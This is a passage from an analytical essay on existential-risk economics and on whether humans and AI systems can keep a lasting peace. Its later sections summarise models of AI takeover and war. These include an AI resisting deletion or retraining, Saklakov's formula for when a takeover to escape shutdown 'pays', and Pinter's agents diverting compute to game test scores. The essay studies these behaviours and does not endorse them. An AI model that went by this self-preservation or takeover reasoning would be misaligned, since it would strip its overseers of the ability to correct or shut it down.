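A is still technology, now measured by the most that society could consume with it. The policy choice x, between 0 and 1, is the share of that maximum that people actually consume, so consumption is C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protections such as pandemic detection or by going without dangerous products. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. The exponent α measures how strongly new technology raises the hazard when policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it.

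With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter, so a society that doubled its technology but kept its consumption constant would halve its hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, which means that a society can always reduce its hazard in this way. Otherwise, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall to zero, which would also destroy civilisation.

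A planner chooses x at every moment to maximise expected well-being over time, giving less weight to later years. At first people are poor and extra consumption is valuable, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is a better future to protect, so the planner starts cutting x. If the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough, the hazard keeps falling. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the turn a "pivot to safety".

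How far the hazard falls depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as consumption rises. The value of one more unit is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. The table uses α = 1 and β = 2, and assumes that technology grows at 2% a year and the planner discounts the future at the same rate.

| γ | Value of an extra unit once consumption has doubled | Hazard in the long run | Can humanity survive for ever? |
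|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of its old value | Settles at 0.5% a year | No |
| 1 | 50% | Falls as 1/t | No |
| 1.5 | 35% | Falls by 0.4% of itself each year | Yes |
| 2 | 25% | Falls by 0.7% of itself each year | Yes |

Lasting survival requires γ to be greater than 1. The planner balances the benefit of 1% more consumption against the harm from the extra hazard it brings, which is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilisation. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so the value of civilisation levels off while the benefit of 1% more consumption shrinks towards zero. The hazard must then shrink too for the benefit and harm to stay in balance. When γ is below 1, the benefit of more consumption and the value of civilisation grow together, and the hazard levels off. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls for ever but still adds up to an infinite total, as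 on the 1/n path.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, a value that favours survival. But such estimates come from people's behaviour at current incomes, and the model applies them to incomes far higher than any economists have observed.

Their worked example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose its constants so that the hazard would be about 0.1% a year today and peak about 25 years from now. At the peak it is nearly 0.2% a year, and humanity's chance of surviving for ever, measured from today, is about 65%. The example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, since they picked today's hazard and the date of the peak.

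Safety on this path is very expensive. In the long run, the share of potential output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year, halving about every 58 years, so within a few centuries society would be giving up most of what it could produce. Consumption still grows, but at 0.8% a year instead of 2%.

Technology can also grow for ever and still grow too slowly for survival to be possible. With the same constants, if it grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, it would have to grow faster than t⁵. A one-off jump forward, by contrast, makes little difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

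### Dangers that come from speed

Both models include only state risk, but building an AI system with unknown and immediate effects, or running a virology laboratory at the frontier of research, adds transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the pace of development and ζ (zeta) measures how much the danger rises with it. If technology develops twice as fast, the world passes through each stage in half the time but at 2^ζ times the hazard. At ζ = 1 these effects cancel, so each discovery carries the same risk however soon it is made. Doubling the pace raises the risk of each stage by 41% at ζ = 1.5 and lowers it by 29% at ζ = 0.5.

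Faster development looks safer when the model includes policy. Once the planner has begun to restrain consumption, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the constants used above. This is because faster development prompts more restraint, and in this model each act of restraint makes every current experiment safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model exaggerates this effect. Some measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, do protect against any number of experiments at once, but others, such as safety equipment, are needed in every laboratory.

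Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since changed how they present their conclusion. In the December 2024 version, they argued that a general acceleration typically lowers cumulative risk unless policy fails badly or acceleration is itself dangerous. In the version of 23 December 2025, they instead ask which growth rate minimises risk, and answer that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but beyond it they have to choose between the two. The reason, according to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is that the safest growth rate is finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but any state risk at all keeps that rate above zero.

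The newer framing is an improvement because it allows for a world that is already growing too fast. The safest growth rate could be positive and still be lower than today's, so the framing doesn't support the stronger claim by 2PM, a business blog, that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. The work is still changing, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a later version dated 5 January 2026.

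Safety research can continue during a pause in AI development, so a pause need not be the kind of stagnation that makes catastrophe certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such a pause. In its baseline, development without a pause has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with state risk and transition risk contributing equally. A pause stops the transition risk, and the state risk falls as researchers learn more. One year of safety research cuts the later hazard to 36% of what it would have been.

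If researchers could keep that up, a permanent pause at a level where the hazard starts at 5% a year would carry a total risk of less than 5%. They probably could not, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. The rate of learning is also an assumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same rate, fitted to a judgement about risk. Still, the example shows that stagnation is fatal in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model because safety stops improving along with everything else.

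Slower development lies between these cases. It gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats the balance between these effects as a factual question that people's preferences cannot settle.

### Dangers that policy misses

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to speeding up all technology together, but investors and governments usually speed up particular technologies. Suppose dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, and separate protections reduce the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)². With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of lasting survival. If people accelerate only the dangerous technology, so that k = 1.5, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance falls to zero. AI capabilities that grew faster than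 the defences against them could have this effect, even if balanced growth would have been safe.

The second model also has a single planner for the whole world, which fits poorly with a theory of futures without a singleton. Real governments would share the benefits of safety, but each would bear the burden of its own restraint. Suppose ten equal countries each count only a tenth of the harm they risk. With the constants from the worked example, once they had started to spend on safety, the hazard at any level of technology would be roughly six times what a single planner would allow. It would still fall at the same rate in the long run, so in this model lasting survival would be possible without a permanent world authority, but much less likely than if the countries cooperated.

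Companies may behave worse than this. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build AGI. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Growing wealth alone would not correct this, but mergers, limits on resources or binding commitments could help in some conditions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing technology could lower cumulative risk if policy failed severely enough for long enough. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments today spend far less on existential safety than even ordinary discounting would justify.

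### Growth with no correction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a scenario in which nobody responds to rising risk. (P(doom) is an informal term for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) AI systems take over permanently, with goals that nobody can correct. They run the economy for human benefit as they understood it at the start, but ignore dangers that appear later. Growth might make a nuclear war or a lethal pathogen more likely, build up poisons in the air and water, or leave people without purpose or social ties.

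Such a takeover is already a decisive outcome, so the model describes a settlement that leaves the danger in place. It also represents any society that grows without managing its risks.

Growiec and Prettner let the hazard rise with the logarithm of consumption, ε log C, where ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the link. This is a mild assumption. If consumption grows exponentially at a rate g, the hazard rises by only a fixed amount, εg, each year. Starting from a hazard of zero, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−εgt²/2), and the expected survival time is

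√(π / (2εg)).

With ε = 0.001 and growth of 10% a year, the expected survival time is about 125 years. The hazard is 0.1% a year after a decade and 1% a year after a century. Humanity has a 61% chance of surviving the first century, 14% of surviving two and 1% of surviving three. Growth of 30% a year would shorten the expected time to 72 years. If growth stayed at 10% but the link between growth and danger were ten times weaker, the expected time would rise only to about 400 years, because it varies with the inverse square root of the link's strength.

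This hazard rises more slowly than the one in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which grows exponentially until their planner acts. Their society can survive because it responds to the danger. Growiec and Prettner agree, and expect that an AI ruler whose goals people could still correct would also reduce the risk.

They then ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. Their main case compares 30% growth under AI rule with 1.75% without it, using a discount rate of 3% and the same γ of 1.5. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away, and a single immediate risk of extinction only if that risk were below 0.28%. If the hazard rose towards a fixed ceiling, the highest acceptable ceiling would be about 0.009% a year, or one in 11,000. If the hazard rose without limit as log consumption did, the planner would never accept it.

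That "never" is slightly too strong. In their notes, Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for values of ε too small for their program to distinguish from zero. A rough calculation from their assumptions puts the limit near 0.000004, at which humanity would last about 1,100 years on average.

The low tolerance for risk also depends heavily on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level at which they set utility to zero. At γ = 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even very large growth could add very little. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, people today consume only about nine times the level at which life is no better than death. Replacing 47,000 with nine raises the acceptable one-off risk from 0.28% to about 21%.

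Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure is easier to defend. They chose it to make a year of life worth about four times a person's yearly consumption, which is close to estimates for the United States. Growiec and Prettner's figure makes a year of life worth more than 400 times as much as yearly consumption, so their planner is a poor guide to how much risk people should accept.

Their case for spending more on safety is more robust. With γ = 1, they find that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With the lower estimate of how well off people are, the figure is still about 70%.

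### Doubts about the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hazard will fall as the time of perils hypothesis requires. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online digest of his work, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis but finds it inadequate. He was responding to Aschenbrenner's single-authored 2020 model, in which consumption increases the hazard and spending on safety reduces it. Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth. A society could consume less and still develop engineered pathogens or dangerous AI.

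One reply is that knowledge does no damage until somebody uses it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, an essay on the 2020 model, points out that a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI and never build them. This makes tying the risk to production more reasonable than it looks. But the essay also questions whether nuclear weapons are much like consumer goods, and giving up luxuries would not make a government give up its warheads.

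Trammell and Aschenbrenner's better reply is that, in their current model, technology raises the hazard directly through A^α, even if consumption stays the same. They believe this answers Thorstad, and it does answer the original objection, but a related doubt remains. Their planner can lower the hazard only because β is greater than α, meaning that giving up a share of consumption reduces danger faster than the same proportional growth in technology raises it. If no affordable cut in consumption could stop a small group from releasing a pathogen, or make a superhuman AI safe, wealth would not help. In his 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner warned of a similar limit, where catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and research brings quickly diminishing returns.

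Nobody has measured these exponents for existential risks. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* criticizes the 2020 model for making humanity's prospects depend on two numbers for which there is little evidence. The same criticism applies to α and β in the newer model.

The historical record mostly favours Thorstad. Natural risks to humanity are very low, and nearly all of today's estimated risk comes from technologies developed since the 1940s. If progress has raised the hazard for eighty years, anyone who expects that trend to reverse needs a positive argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have one, and their model also predicts a rising hazard in the years before the peak. The record is therefore weak evidence against them, though it does not support them either.

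### Resilience

A society could also become safer by getting better at absorbing damage. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations, so they urge institutional reform. Their argument parallels Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, with institutional capacity in place of wealth.

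Resilience can lower the hazard even while incidents become more common. Suppose the world has 100 serious AI incidents a year, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The hazard is then 0.1% a year. If incidents double every ten years and the chance that each causes a catastrophe halves every ten years, the hazard stays at 0.1% and catastrophe is eventually certain. If incidents grow at the same rate but the chance halves every seven years, the hazard summed over all future years is about 0.034, which gives humanity a 97% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

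Much of this work needs no world planner. A hospital that can run without its AI systems for a week protects its own patients, and an electricity company that can restart its grid by hand protects its own revenue. Both also make failures elsewhere less likely to spread. This eases the problem of the ten countries, since those who pay for resilience keep more of the benefit, but a company still has little reason to prepare for a disaster large enough to bankrupt it even if it prepared.

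The case for resilience is strongest against the slow accumulation of damage that Kasirzadeh fears, because each repair makes the next shock less dangerous. Resilience would help much less against the kind of superhuman AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which could defeat every defence at once. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously that AI may automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon has reason to treat resilience as a way to gain time.

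### What evidence would show the hazard falling

Survival alone provides very little evidence about whether risk is falling. By standard statistics, eighty years without an existential catastrophe can rule out only a constant hazard above about 3.7% a year, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a hazard above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one. Evidence of a falling hazard therefore has to come from the causes of catastrophe and from smaller disasters.

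Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives a reason to look at how much people sacrifice for safety. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly 0.0001% of world output. They think this greatly underestimates the relevant sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and efforts aimed mainly at smaller disasters. They note that three centuries ago people had almost no concept of a human-made existential catastrophe, so spending has risen from about nothing. For AI in particular, Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022 and that 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The rise in spending fits the Kuznets curve, but these amounts are tiny compared with what the planner in either model would eventually spend.

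Spending also shows only that people are trying. Tests that stay equally realistic as technology improves would be better evidence. Inspectors could regularly try to buy the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen using the best AI help available that year, or disconnect a city's AI systems without warning and time the recovery. If inspectors failed to buy the ingredients more often each year and the city recovered faster, despite more capable attackers and heavier reliance on AI, protection would be improving faster than the danger was growing. Counts of real incidents would also help if investigators searched equally hard every year and reported how close each incident came to spreading out of control.

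Even then, total risk could stay constant while every known danger shrank. Suppose every dangerous technology starts with a hazard of 0.1% a year, which halves every decade as people learn to manage it. Each technology then adds about 1.4 percentage points to cumulative risk over its lifetime. If a new one arrives every twenty years, the total hazard averages 0.07% a year indefinitely. Humanity would have about an even chance of surviving a thousand years, and catastrophe would be certain eventually. For the total to fall towards zero, new dangers would have to arrive less and less often, or each would have to start out safer than the last.

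## The view that humans and AI systems can keep a lasting balance

On this view, advanced AI systems could stay dangerous for centuries without attacking anyone, as long as they do better by living alongside people. They can get what they want without taking control. Peace lasts, even if some AI systems don't share people's goals, because each side expects to lose more from a fight than it could gain. Countries and companies with conflicting goals mostly live this way already.

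### Why each side might strike first

The most developed proposal of this kind is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They start from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%. An AI that plans ahead has reason to resist, because deletion would end its pursuit of its own goals. Governments would probably side with the company, so the AI has a motive to disable humanity as a whole.

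Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AI systems as a one-round game. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or hold back and pursue its own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on the assumption that striking first is a real advantage. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit better, but they chose this one because it is the hardest to escape.

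Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted is also unreliable. With the payoffs above, humans could exploit the AI but treat it well enough to leave it 1,500, keeping 3,500 for themselves, and the AI would prefer this to fighting. But if a one-sided attack brought only 3,999, no such arrangement would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI would also know that humans would gain by breaking their promise later.

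### From one fight to many trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, which companies already have. An AI could then sell people a vaccine formula in return for computing time, and use that time for its own goals. Courts can easily enforce a sale, but a contract not to fight would be worthless because there might be no court left after a fight to enforce it.

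In one model, each trade between humans and AI systems gives both sides a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than either could get from a surprise attack. An attack ends all future trade, so a patient side prefers to keep trading.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if the discount rate is high enough, no number of trades is sufficient. If each side values the next trade at a fraction δ of the present one, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Peace therefore lasts at discount rates of up to about 20% a year if there is one trade a day, but only up to 0.06% if there is one trade a year. A chance that the relationship will end for some other reason has the same effect as discounting, so in an unresolved future the background risk of catastrophe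 makes peace less valuable.

Rights do not remove the danger of mutual attack either, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 5,500 to each side, holding back makes sense only if the chance that the other side will attack is below one in three. If trade is worth 10,000, it makes sense up to a chance of 83%. Because trust matters so much, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AI systems could threaten anyone. People would then be paying for work they could have taken, which would be good evidence that they meant to cooperate.

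The evidence that trade discourages violence comes from conflicts between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But a review that Salib and Goldstein cite found only about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. None of this research involves a case where one side might soon be able to do without the other.

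### AI systems that need nothing from people

For trade to continue, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which could keep human work valuable as long as an AI had better uses for its scarcest resource. Their example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by paying people to look after its servers, since people do not need advanced chips to live. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let them starve.

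They make an explicit exception for an AI that could defeat humanity while losing or risking almost nothing, and that would gain nothing from trade. If the first AI systems to be considered for rights are this powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect only an extraordinarily powerful AI to meet these conditions, because even a small chance of losing, or of people destroying what it hoped to seize, would reduce what an AI could expect to gain by attacking.

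However, rights could help a weaker AI reach the point where it no longer needed people. It might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become more capable, and then attack, when people would have lost whatever chance they might have had in an earlier war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, with penalties based on how much a violation adds to an AI's power. They would also deny AI systems full privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. People could also prepare to destroy something that AI systems value more than humans do, such as the factories that make the most advanced chips. Even a shutdown system that worked only some of the time would make an attack less attractive.

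These measures protect people only if someone can enforce them against increasingly capable AI systems. The exception therefore matters more over centuries than over the first few decades, which are Salib and Goldstein's main concern.

### War as a failed bargain

Even enemies with nothing to trade have a reason to avoid war, because fighting destroys things they could have shared. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars moved from seeing war as a pursuit of victory to seeing it as a failure of bargaining. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human abilities and conflicting goals.

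Suppose humans and AI systems dispute resources worth 1 in total. The AI side would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. On average, the AI side would get p(1 − d) from fighting and humans would get (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to only 1 − d, so a peaceful division has an extra d to share. Both sides do better than in a war if the AI side's portion lies between

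p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If each side is equally likely to win and a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, each side expects to get 40% by fighting, so both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

Wars still happen, partly because each side can be too optimistic about winning. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70%, while humans put theirs at 60%. With the same 20% loss, the AI side will insist on at least 56% of the resources and humans on at least 48%. Those demands add up to 104%, so no deal will satisfy both sides.

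Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. Test scores are weak evidence of who would win a war, nobody has fought this kind of war, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. Many people may also refuse to believe that AI systems can fight at all. Better tests and better tools for understanding how AI systems work would help, but each side would still have a reason to bluff.

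A change in power can cause war even if both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose the resources produce 100 units in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles who gets them in both. War destroys 20% of the output in each period it affects. The AI side has a 10% chance of winning in the first period and a 90% chance in the second.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units in each period, or 144 in total. If they wait, at best they get all 100 units in the first period. In the second period, the AI side could expect 72 units from fighting, so it will accept nothing less, which leaves humans at most 28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 128 units, so humans attack.

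Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 75 units in each period and the AI side 25. Humans would get 150 in total instead of the 144 they can expect from an early war, and the AI side would get 50 instead of 16. But once the AI side was stronger, it would demand at least 72, and no earlier promise could stop it. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem. In this example the danger is that humans will attack early, because they have the most to fear from waiting, though an AI that expected their attack might strike first.

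A smaller shift in power could make peace possible. If the AI side's chance of winning rose only to 40%, humans could still expect 48 units from a war in the second period. A deal that gave them everything in the first period would be worth at least 148 to them. Trade could also make peace possible. In the original example, if peaceful exchange added more than 8 units in each period and humans could keep all of it, they would do better by waiting.

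Goldstein expects large shifts in power, because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and could help improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power directly. AI systems that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who agreed to let AI systems improve themselves. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. This would give the two sides time to adjust their bargain in small steps, but someone would have to enforce the limit.

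If war did break out, it might also be hard to contain. Human enemies often limit a war by sparing civilians or stopping at a border, because each side can retaliate in kind. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

### A condition for peace

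In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) reduces the AI's side of the problem to its net gain from fighting. If this gain is zero or positive, there is no stable peace, because people who understand the AI's incentives will try to shut it down before it attacks. If the gain is negative, peace can be an equilibrium but is not guaranteed, since each side might still attack because it expects the other to.

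In Saklakov's model, an AI earns one unit of reward at each step and values each later step at a fraction γ of the one before. People shut it down with probability p at every step. It can instead take over at a one-off cost C, losing the current step's reward but removing the risk of shutdown for ever. Its net gain from fighting is

Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − C − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth 50.25 units to the AI, and a takeover is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in taking over. The AI should therefore take over if it would lose less than 48.75 units by doing so. For a less patient AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, the threshold is about 3.7 units.

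Saklakov concludes that people need to align AI systems so well that an AI would itself regard harming humans as an enormous loss. But under the formula, peace is also possible with an AI that does not care about humans, as the table shows for γ = 0.99. The last column is calculated without Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Instead, the AI loses nothing by fighting unless the takeover fails, in which case it is left with nothing.

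| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which fighting pays | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | Fighting never pays | Fighting never pays |

People can therefore make peace more attractive by rarely shutting down AI systems that behave well, while keeping the ability to shut down any that attack. Legal rights could help make this restraint believable. Trade would also help. If a takeover reduced the AI's later reward by a tenth because people no longer worked for it, taking over would be worth about 89 units, less than the 91 it would get from cooperating if its chance of shutdown were 0.1%.

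The model holds the AI's power fixed, which is an important gap. Saklakov notes that the analysis would change if waiting made a takeover easier or more likely to succeed. An AI could then expect to lose more than it gains by fighting today and still plan to fight later.

### When people are no longer a threat

An AI that no longer needed people might also have less reason to harm them. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI governance, argues this in a forum post sharing Salib and Goldstein's paper (Barnett, 2024). As AI systems grow more powerful, Barnett argues, people own a smaller share of what an AI might want and can do less to interfere with its plans, so greed and fear both become weaker motives for attacking them.

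Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight starts from the same imbalance but reaches the opposite conclusion, because even a smaller gain can be worth taking if the cost is low enough. Suppose everything people own is worth 1% of an AI's wealth. If seizing it would cost the AI 2% of its wealth, the AI should leave people alone, but if better weapons cut that cost to 0.5%, it should attack, even though people are no more of a threat than before. Barnett's argument therefore holds only if the cost of attacking people does not fall faster than the value of what they own. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that exchange alone cannot keep people safe once AI is far more capable.

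The economist Robin Hanson argues that shared law could deter AI systems from robbing humans. He expects AI systems to need laws to settle their own disputes over property and contracts peacefully. If the same laws protect humans, an AI that robbed humans would weaken the rules that protect it from other AI systems. People might then remain safe long after they had lost the power to defend themselves, much as frail people with savings are safe in a well-run country today.

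The Portuguese Inquisition, which Salib and Goldstein cite for another purpose, both supports Hanson's argument and shows its limits. The Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to an arrested merchant could not get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Robbing one group damaged trade for everyone, as Hanson's argument predicts. But the Inquisition carried on, because it kept the property while others bore most of the losses. AI systems might also agree on laws that protected only AI systems, and such laws could easily distinguish them from humans.

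### Losses that recur without collapse

A balance could also be much less orderly than a bargain between two sides. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which AI agents keep misusing some of the resources that people give them. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the problem. The agent values both its firm's profit and its own score. The more capacity agents divert, the more likely the economy is to suffer a common loss that destroys part of its total output.

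Market prices limit how much capacity the agents divert. When they divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to do more of it. The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect, because a loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive as a loss becomes more likely.

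These two forces can produce very different outcomes in the same economy. In one of Pinter's illustrations, a common loss destroys 99% of output. Agents might divert about 3% of capacity, which implies a 14% chance of a loss, or about 87%, which makes a loss almost certain. Each outcome sustains itself, because agents that expect others to divert a lot have less reason to do useful work. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. Those answers are guesses and so weak evidence about the real economy.

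A longer-run version of the model resembles the century of incidents and recoveries. After a common loss, households save less and the economy has less AI capacity in the next period. Useful AI work becomes scarcer and more valuable, so agents divert less. Saving then gradually rebuilds the capacity, and diversion can grow again. The losses can keep recurring without either side winning.

Several assumptions limit the damage. A common loss destroys only part of output and kills nobody, so there is always something to rebuild from. Agents never divert everything, because useful work becomes more valuable without limit as it becomes scarcer. In the main version, every agent is too small to affect prices or the overall risk, and none tries to take control of the economy. Firms can produce nothing without human workers, so people are always needed.

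The model therefore explains how misbehaviour could persist without growing out of control, but it cannot show that catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose each period lasts a year and one common loss in a thousand is an existential catastrophe. Humanity would have about an 87% chance of surviving a thousand years if the yearly chance of a common loss were 14%, and about a 37% chance if such a loss happened almost every year.

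### What has to stay true

Any of these balances can last only if every AI system strong enough to attack people or escape their control would be worse off for trying. Trade, the threat of retaliation and shared law are different ways to keep this true, and progress in AI could weaken all of them. One powerful AI system could end the peace even if most others preferred it. People must also keep preferring peace, and they may not if they expect to be much weaker in ten years.

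A long peace would be weak evidence that the peace was secure. Suppose an AI system would lose three times as much from a war as it could gain, but new technology reduces that ratio by 3% a year. After about 36 years, war would become the better choice for the AI. Until then, it would honour its contracts, and people would see a growing record of cooperation. To notice the change, people would have to measure what AI systems still bought from them and how much damage humans could still do in a war.

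Both sides must also understand the balance in much the same way. People might restore the balance after each advance in AI by finding new work, building new defences or rewriting the law. But they would have to succeed every time, and their chance of failing would have to shrink fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite.

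## Whether humans keep leverage once AI no longer needs them

A balance between humans and AI systems can last only if people have something to offer the AI systems or some way to threaten them. Today people have both, because they make the chips and supply the electricity that AI systems run on, and they can switch most of these systems off. Those who think an unresolved future must end expect this leverage to disappear as AI improves, while those who think a balance can last expect people to keep enough of it or find a substitute.

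### Institutions that needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems have also needed human work and thought to run, so they have had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underestimate how much this need has mattered, because nobody has seen a society without it.

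Firms pay wages because they need people's work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of American output had stayed near 60% for over a century and consumer spending made up about 70% of output, so firms mostly paid people to make things for other people. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff will lose business to firms that replace theirs. Wages then shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want. The shift could begin before AI can do the work, since students and employers who expect a job to disappear will stop investing in the skills for it.

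Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people might still live comfortably on dividends or state benefits while most of the economy serves ends other than theirs. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is booming.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the co-authors, doubts that investments would protect people who had lost their wages. When he commented, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so they were missing some of the largest gains. New laws or stock market listings could fix that. His other point is harder to answer. A worker whose life savings are stolen can go on earning, but in a world without wages everyone would be like a pensioner, who may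 starve if the pension is lost.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey, and guards can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need none of this cooperation, and protest would lose much of its force. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws.

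Oil-rich countries partly show how states may treat people they need less. Rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. So states can have reasons to serve people other than needing their labour. Neither example shows how a state that needs nobody would behave, though, since Norway still taxes its citizens and staffs its courts and army with them.

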